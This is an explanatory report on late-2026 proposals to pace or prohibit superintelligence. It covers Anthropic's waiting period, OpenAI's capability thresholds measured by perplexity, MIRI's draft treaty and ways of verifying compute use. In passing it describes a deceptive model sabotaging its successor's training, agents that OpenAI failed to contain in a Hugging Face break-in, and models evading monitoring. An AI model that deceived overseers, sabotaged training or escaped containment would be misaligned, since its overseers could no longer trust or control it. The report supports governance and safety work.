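Each step would require a government to reveal more than the last. A government could keep its models secret while promising not to use AI for a particular kind of weapon. Shared testing would require it to let foreigners examine a model before the model went on sale. A limit on the speed of AI development would require it to let them find out what a laboratory is doing, even if the laboratory isn't releasing anything.

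Amodei doesn't insist on the order of the three steps and expects some to be much harder than others. In November he described the third as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would therefore have to accept limits on its AI development from a country that was also restricting its access to the technology. The controls might give American negotiators something to trade, but only if they were willing to relax them.

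### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned parts of the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Three of his five principles would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two are pacing the frontier and setting a speed limit to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete.

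Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model that advanced the frontier would have to wait before using it in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, as an experiment. This period could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

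Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing to do is stop. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. At 14 days each, the waits would add

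6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which is roughly the lower half of the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. His legal proposal is therefore on the right scale for his own argument, whereas Anthropic's voluntary version is not.

Both totals are probably too high, because a company could continue its research with the previous model during each wait. But the wait would be useful as a quarantine even if it barely changed the timetable. A deceptive new model could sabotage the training of its successor, and the wait gives people a chance to discover the deception before the model works on that training. Two weeks is a short time for this, although the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in learned a good deal in six days.

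### OpenAI's institutions

OpenAI's plans first addressed who should control the pace of AI progress. In June, its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that democratic processes should set the pace, rather than any single lab, company or interest group. Most of the blueprint concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests frontier models.

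Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

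Amodei's proposal of the same month would have let the government block the model. OpenAI relies on publicity instead, since a company that ignored CAISI's advice would have to do so openly. Publicity might restrain a company that cares about its reputation with customers, but probably not one that thinks it will lose the race if it waits.

OpenAI's blueprint gives elected governments more information about the pace of development than power over it. CAISI would urgently develop ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check the developers' figures. OpenAI argues that policymakers need these measurements to make good decisions about pace. That is true, but a government that discovered dangerous progress would still need a separate law to act on it.

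OpenAI has proposed both an international forum and a US-led body that could include China. The June blueprint starts with democracies, which would develop compatible safety rules, trusted channels for sharing information and joint responses to serious incidents. The existing network of national AI safety institutes could then help build methods for governments to check whether agreed safeguards were being implemented effectively. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

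Like Amodei, OpenAI wants stronger export controls, and it describes America's lead in computing power as a "frontier safety strategy". A lead could give American developers room to slow down, but it will be hard to persuade China to join a body led by a rival that regards staying ahead as part of the safety plan.

### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to increase people's power over their own lives, and for that reason they favour both continuing to build it and limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

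They propose two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in full in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each capability threshold. Altman added, in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased "and as human capabilities grow".

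The last condition could be a loophole. People's unaided abilities change slowly, but people with AI assistants can do far more than they could a few years ago. If the assistants count, each generation of AI could help raise the limit for the next.

Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they do not say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rule. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He would be close to right if each developer judged its own safeguards, but unfair if someone outside the company judged whether they were sufficient, because a developer that failed could then be stuck below the threshold for years.

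The idea of such a threshold is older than the essay. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted society to decide the limits on powerful AI systems democratically in an earlier note on superintelligence. They warned against applying similar standards to technology far below that threshold. OpenAI has now added a possible way to measure it.

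### Perplexity

The measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen.

If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 1 ÷ ¼ = 4, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

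Real probabilities vary from word to word, so the general formula uses their geometric mean. For N words to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

For example, a model that gave one correct word a probability of ½ and the next a probability of ⅛ would also have a perplexity of 4, because (½ × ⅛)^(−½) = 4.

Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. OpenAI measures it on a collection of its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, or a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. On the same assumption, GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 is a perplexity of 2.4, or a typical probability of 42%. Small differences in loss can therefore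 separate very different models, and a limit on capability would be set as a minimum loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that the other methods mainly "harness" it. If so, measuring how well a model predicts text tracks the main source of progress directly, while a mathematics or programming test measures only one result of that progress. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores as a first step towards a common scientific basis for pacing, even though this helps competitors.

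Perplexity would also reflect efficiency gains that a limit on computing power would miss. Tenobrus, who works at METR, is not sure perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, which seems to account for much of the acceleration in AI research. These gains would show up as a lower loss.

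In November, OpenAI found a link between text prediction and silent reasoning, which is another reason to care about perplexity in particular. If the first threshold depends on whether people can monitor a model, a falling loss is a useful warning that monitoring may soon get harder.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

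First, loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches it skills such as solving problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
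| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that loss must not fall below 0.88 would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its o3, which scored 12 points higher. This is good evidence against a limit based on loss alone.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. For example, a company that wanted to stay within a limit measured on source code might leave some code out of pretraining and teach programming later. The measured loss would be higher, but the finished model might be nearly as capable. Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.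 A common test would help, but someone would have to keep it secret from every developer so that none could train on it.

Finally, Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's November study gives this some support, since it found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The cap is meant to keep models easy to monitor, but it could have the opposite effect by encouraging this kind of training.

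The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Kaplan explains that Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the table is an argument only against a narrower rule based on loss alone. The third objection is more serious, because the incentive would remain under any set of measures that restrained pretraining more tightly than reinforcement learning.

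Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to oaoage. On the last of these, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is much closer than perplexity to what Amodei wants to slow down. However, it requires a judgment about whether a person or a model led each piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anyone with the model and the text could repeat a calculation of loss.

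### The plans side by side

Google DeepMind's leaders have been less specific about how to control the pace. In his July proposal, Hassabis agrees most clearly with Amodei and OpenAI on the need for third-party testing. Testing would slow a company down only if someone could act on a bad result, and Amodei's and OpenAI's June proposals differed on that point.

| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the plan limits | The use of new models to improve later ones, and the overall rate of progress | How capable AI becomes relative to people |
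| Main measure | Days of waiting, with several measures of capability and automated research | Perplexity and other measurements |
| Who decides | Legislators set the rules; in the June plan, the government can block a release after outside tests | Democratic processes decide the pace; in the June plan, developers decide on releases; nobody yet has the job of judging the November thresholds |
| Law or voluntary standards | Law, with Anthropic following parts of it early | National law, plus limits that developers could adopt before one passes |
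| Antitrust | Government support for forms of coordination that are legally difficult | Legal certainty for companies that work together on safety |
| What has no number | The overall rate of progress | The first threshold and the safeguards needed to pass it |

OpenAI's position on law has changed since June. In its blueprint, the company already asked for mandatory evaluations, audits and penalties for companies that broke the rules, but it left the decision to release a model with the developer. Altman and Brockman now propose that society must see sufficient safeguards before a developer passes a threshold, which requires somebody to have the power to refuse permission. OpenAI has not yet explained whether CAISI or anyone else would get that power.

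### The antitrust obstacle

Any agreement between rival developers to slow down must comply with competition law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to make weaker models or release them later, customers could argue that the companies had conspired to give them worse products.

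Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Developers who said racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

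The legal risk varies between parts of the plans. Anthropic can wait 14 days without anyone else's agreement, so that step carries little risk. Sharing information about threats, test methods and lessons from incidents is somewhat riskier, and OpenAI asks for legal certainty to cover it. The limit on the rate of progress in Amodei's second step carries the most risk. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible way to persuade companies to join, but a lawyer suing them could use the statement against them.

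Pachocki's limits may be legally safer because, as Kaplan describes the proposal, each lab would adopt them individually. But that might not be enough, because courts can infer an agreement from rivals' similar behaviour combined with other evidence of coordination. Public appeals for everyone to accept the same limit might count as such evidence. Plaintiffs have already made this kind of argument in suing four of Meta's competitors.

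A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would largely avoid the legal risk, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals. Companies can also generally lobby together for such a law. This is a strong practical reason to prefer Amodei's legislation to a voluntary pact, but legislation wouldn't help in the months or years before Congress acts. OpenAI has promised to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, so it may face the legal risk first.

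### What happens if safety research falls behind

OpenAI has published perplexity scores for years without choosing one as a limit, but the lack of a standard for monitoring is more important. Even if developers agreed on a loss of 0.70 as the first threshold, they would still need to know what share of a model's misbehaviour a monitor must catch before they could go further, and how determined a model it must handle. Without that standard, a company under commercial pressure could decide that its monitoring was good enough when it reached the limit.

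The plans would also have very different effects if monitoring kept getting worse, as the UK's AI Security Institute fears. Under Amodei's speed limit, the wait would end after 60 or 90 days whether or not anyone had solved the problem, and the developer could then use the model to build its successor unless another rule prevented it. Under OpenAI's threshold, development beyond that point would have to stop until someone could demonstrate sufficient safeguards, however long that took. This is much closer to the pause that Amodei calls undesirable. Altman and Brockman accept it in principle, since they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei's rule is less demanding but would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check that the waiting period has passed than judge whether a safeguard is sufficient.

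## What international agreement do independent alignment groups want?

Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's capability thresholds would let companies continue towards superintelligence, but more slowly or in stages. Some independent alignment groups want governments to forbid companies from developing it. Others would accept superintelligence around 2040, or want to rule out a few specific dangers. Members of these groups often sign each other's statements, which makes the groups look more united than they are.

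MIRI wants one of the strictest agreements. It thinks layered defences would fail against a system that outclassed its overseers, and it argues in *The Problem* that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. In November 2025, its technical governance team set out a possible halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. The team calls its numbers best guesses and expects negotiators to change them.

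### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft begins with the United States and China, where most frontier development happens. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The two governments would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The council would act only by consensus, so either founder could block a decision. A technical body under the council would run the system and keep its definitions up to date. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

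Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting the computation used in training. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
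|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. A commenter on *New report*, the LessWrong post announcing the draft, put the largest training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the 10²⁴ limit.

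Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at low precision, and a well-run training job might use half of that. The largest unmonitored cluster would therefore reach 10²² FLOP in

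10²² ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 625,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, which is about two years. Someone could secretly carry out a run that needed approval, but a banned one would be impractical.

Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years, and an unmonitored training run could then match one that the draft agreement bans today. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought a gain equal to about two years of progress.

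For this reason the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research.

The research rules are the least finished part of the draft. A LessWrong reader summarised them as setting up a committee to decide what counts as research towards human-level AI and ban it. One of the drafters replied that the team didn't yet have good answers about the details. Scientists would need to know exactly which research was banned, because they could go to prison for publishing a paper.

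### What would stay legal, and for how long

People could keep using existing AI models, and factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track them. Scientists could still use AI for drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and other specific tasks, as long as their work didn't advance AI's general abilities. The technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety evaluations.

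The permission to use existing models depends on an assumption that now looks doubtful. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running those models could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its own AI research and development. If that is roughly right, an agreement signed now would probably need to restrict how AI companies use the models they already have.

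The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want governments to be ready for decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions when several conditions hold:

- alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they face
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence
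- there are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the development

A country could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes. Scher and colleagues state this explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better. The threat might deter a small state, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and a veto on the council that would review the attack.

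Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. On the last point, they argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They also accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign such an agreement.

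### The superintelligence statement

The much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* has far more supporters, with more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The Future of Life Institute, a US-based campaign and research group, launched it in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should not lift before there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

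Researchers could meet the first condition by solving the technical problem, but the public could still refuse. MIRI's suggested conditions include no separate test of public consent. The statement leaves open who would judge whether either condition had been met and who would enforce the ban.

In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues present the draft agreement as what such a prohibition could look like in practice. That doesn't mean Prince Harry and the other signatories have endorsed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, let alone air strikes on data centres.

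The signatories disagree about whether they are asking for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes Max Tegmark, then its president, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio discusses how to advance safely towards superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls creating it immoral and completely unnecessary, so he might oppose it even if Bengio's research succeeded.

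The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. This is good evidence of public support for the first condition. Tegmark's claim that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence is less well supported. It seems to come from the finding that only 5% supported existing, unregulated AI development. People can want regulation without objecting to superintelligence.

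### Demands to governments and legislators

By September 2026, the Future of Life Institute had to respond to companies that were themselves asking for a slower pace. Anthony Aguirre, now its president, did so on 24 September, after Altman and Amodei had briefed the UN Security Council. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing but thought the situation required more practical action. He asked every country to:

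- license AI systems before development and again before release
- make companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement
- shut companies that can't meet basic safety requirements out of the market

Any government could start on this list without waiting for a treaty, which is an advantage because President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. Countries without a frontier developer have some influence over those with one because they control access to their own markets. But a small country acting alone would probably lose access to the product without getting the developer to change it.

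Four days later, the institute's policy director issued a second *Statement* in response to a joint call by heads of state. Brakel (2026) called the companies' offer to accept on-site inspectors an excellent first step, but insisted that governments must not give the companies a liability shield in return. He also wanted countries to prepare for a deal that includes China and the United States by investing in ways to verify how AI hardware is used.

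Aguirre and Brakel both spoke for the institute, but Aguirre wanted to "halt" the development of recursive self-improvement, while Brakel wanted companies to "limit" its use until research had made it safe. Anthropic could claim that its 14-day wait already limits the use of new models in research, but not that it has halted the development of recursive self-improvement.

The campaign group ControlAI makes the case for prohibition directly to legislators. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* summarises its demand that Canada negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories include Liberal and Conservative MPs, several senators, and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed for all of the party's MPs. A demand this strong doesn't usually attract support from so many parties, but the signatures don't bind the Canadian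 government.

US Senator Sanders and Representative Casar went further in September and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #185* that it no longer seemed so crazy that such a bill might pass.

### Delay without a lasting ban

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, was one of the experts who endorsed ControlAI's Canadian statement. His own group wants something milder than MIRI does. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

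Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal. The two countries would regulate frontier AI together, so each could take time over safety without fearing that the other was cutting corners. In the Semafor interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls it the least bad plan he knows of. Even with the slowdown, he thinks the economy might double every year.

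Kokotajlo can support both a prohibition and Plan A without contradicting himself, because a prohibition may be temporary. But "prohibition" is such a broad term that an MP who signs ControlAI's statement might have in mind a ten-year delay, MIRI's open-ended halt or a permanent ban.

METR and the Center for AI Safety are harder to place. METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023 and investigates developers' models, and this work supports thresholds and outside checks. But evaluators would also be useful under a ban, so the work doesn't commit METR to pacing over a ban. Tenobrus's support for perplexity as a measure for pacing was one METR employee's view.

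The Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition and describes it as building on earlier letters of this kind. But the 2023 statement did not choose a remedy, and reporting a call for prohibition does not amount to endorsing it. Both organisations are therefore better evidence of agreement about the danger than of support for either remedy.

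### Red lines agreed by Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists from the two countries that any agreement would need. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of China founded the dialogues with Bengio and Russell, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The group has met five times, from Oxford in 2023 to London in 2026.

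At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists agreed on red lines that AI development should not cross. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) lists AI that improves itself, copies itself or helps develop weapons of mass destruction. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that the scientists compared the necessary cooperation to Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear war. The next day, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

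A red line forbids a particular ability or action, so a developer could in principle build superintelligence without crossing one. But a strict rule against self-improvement might affect companies sooner than a ban on superintelligence would, because they already use AI to help build its successors. The dialogues are good evidence that scientists on both sides of the Pacific can agree on the problem, but weaker evidence that Beijing would sign a treaty, since scientists can't commit their governments and it is easy to express enthusiasm at a meeting.

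*Red Lines*, a separate global appeal, asked governments to reach an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. In early December, governments had less than four weeks left to meet that deadline. Choosing the lines is also difficult. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a meeting in Athens identified seven areas, including loss of control, lethal autonomous weapons and children's safety, but did not fully agree on the specific lines.

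| Proposal | What it would restrict | When superintelligence could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs, some AI research and unmonitored chips | When alignment research has a strong record and a monitored project is ready, potentially after decades |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
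| ControlAI's Canadian campaign | Development of superintelligence | No condition in the demand |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The pace of frontier AI, under joint US–China regulation | 2040 in the scenario |
| Beijing red lines | Self-improvement, self-copying and help with weapons of mass destruction | No date or condition |

### Can researchers learn alignment from stronger models?

Supporters of Plan A and of MIRI's draft argued over the two approaches on LessWrong after the draft appeared. They disagree mostly about whether people should keep building stronger models to learn how to align them.

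A supporter of Plan A argued that alignment research needs smarter models as well as time. Such models can work as research assistants, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible on weaker ones. Developers could therefore continue until they reached the most capable models they could confidently control. He also reported that long international halts often broke down in his group's war games. This is probably the best argument against MIRI's plan, because if an agreement collapsed after twelve years, the race would restart with faster chips and without twelve years of experience with stronger models.

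Scher and colleagues reply that a model able to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be dangerous, while safer models might be too weak to help quickly. The plan works only if early human-level AI is aligned, or if people can get useful work out of it when it isn't. They think each is unlikely, and that it would be hard to know which situation we were in.

The two sides disagree about whether any range of capability is both useful enough and safe enough. Nobody knows, and MIRI's training limits would make it very hard to find out. But the Hugging Face break-in is a bad sign for Plan A, because OpenAI failed to contain agents that were well short of superintelligence. Under any meaningful standard for "confidently control", the most capable model that qualifies may be weaker than the ones companies already have.

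Another commenter suggested a compromise in which safety researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it, and an independent panel would verify the need. MIRI's draft already allows exemptions for safety evaluations, so adding this would take little rewriting. Stronger models would then be an exception that someone had to justify, whereas under Plan A they are part of the method.

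### Who has to prove safety?

At the first of the international dialogues, in 2023, Bengio asked developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* also quotes Russell, who added that developers who can't do this may not build. The superintelligence statement and Aguirre's licences also put the burden of proof on developers. MIRI's draft goes further and treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence.

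OpenAI's thresholds would also put the burden on the developer, whereas Amodei's waiting period leaves it to others to find a problem before the period ends.

The best reply to the prohibitionists is that nobody can prove a system is safe if building it is banned. The Plan A supporter on LessWrong proposed an easier test, in which developers would show that they could control a model even if it were misaligned. Engineers can study whether they can do this using a real model. Without some such test, a temporary prohibition could become permanent because no evidence would be enough to lift it.

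MIRI bases its answer on the size of the stakes. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators and others routinely act against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people than extinction would. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. But even at 1%, it would be strange to make the public prove that an AI system is dangerous before its developer had to show that it is safe.

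### Do partial measures lead to a ban or replace it?

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its draft all at once. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI, and halting frontier work later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a possible route in which the United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits. The initial promise is close to the first rung of Amodei's ladder, a ban on narrow, dangerous uses.

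One of the LessWrong commenters therefore saw little difference between the two camps for the near future. In this commenter's view, a shutdown is Plan A plus two or three more steps, which wouldn't seem especially hard once the world had managed the rest. Similarly, the Plan A supporter argued that if MIRI's international body ever began to approve new development, the world would be more or less back in Plan A.

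Others fear that small measures will replace large ones. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that companies talk of slowing down to placate everyone while they pursue superintelligence at full speed. A commenter objected that a company already racing at full speed wouldn't need to placate people who want it to race. This isn't a strong objection, because the company also has to satisfy worried employees, regulators and voters.

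Brakel's liability shield is a more concrete example of how a partial measure could make a stronger agreement harder to reach. If companies accepted inspectors in exchange for legal protection, they would have less reason to agree to anything stricter later. A register of chips, advance notice of training runs and inspectors without a liability shield would be useful to both camps, since neither a slowdown nor a ban could work without them.

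By MIRI's own figures, going step by step would also make the limit harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, it would fall to a ninth during two years of confidence-building. Negotiators would then have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²³ to keep out equally capable models, and enforcing it would require finding smaller clusters of chips.

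## Could an agreement be verified, and will governments join one?

A slowdown or a ban would need chip registers, inspectors and advance notices that work between governments that distrust each other. Some of these methods are ready to use, while others are mainly proposals. The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither has accepted any limit on how fast it develops AI.

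### Finding a training run and knowing what it does

An outsider can detect a training run just by noticing that somebody is using a lot of chips, but to verify that the run is legal, they also have to find out what the chips are computing.

How hard detection is depends on the size of the run. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in a well-run training job, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. One of the largest runs so far, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would therefore need

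5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 58,000 chips.

Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The whole cluster would draw about 81 megawatts, enough for at least 60,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a building large enough to hold it, and the local electricity company would know about it. But a run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only about 116 chips, which would draw about 160 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary warehouse.

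Large runs are therefore fairly easy to detect, but it is harder to know what they are for. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside could look for the heavy traffic between chips that pretraining usually produces. This check is less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which resembles ordinary use.

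The companies' own plans would be hard to verify by monitoring chips. Amodei's waiting period bars a developer from using a new model in research, but a model uses chips the same way whether it is writing research code or code for a customer. Someone would have to read the company's internal logs to check compliance. Checking OpenAI's capability thresholds would require access to the model itself.

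### Chips, data centres, meters and insiders

Scher and colleagues want to start by finding the chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would trace existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

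A chip register shows who has the chips and where, but not what they are being used for. It will also have gaps, since smugglers already evade American export controls. If the world had ten million chips as powerful as an H100 and the search missed 1% of them, the missing 100,000 could support one of today's largest runs, though the cheater would have to power 58,000 of them without anyone noticing. Exceeding MIRI's limit would take only about a hundred. A register with gaps could therefore help enforce a ceiling near today's frontier, but a limit as low as MIRI's needs a nearly complete register. However, a single run just above MIRI's limit would be much less dangerous than a secret frontier project, so a few missed chips would not defeat the limit's purpose.

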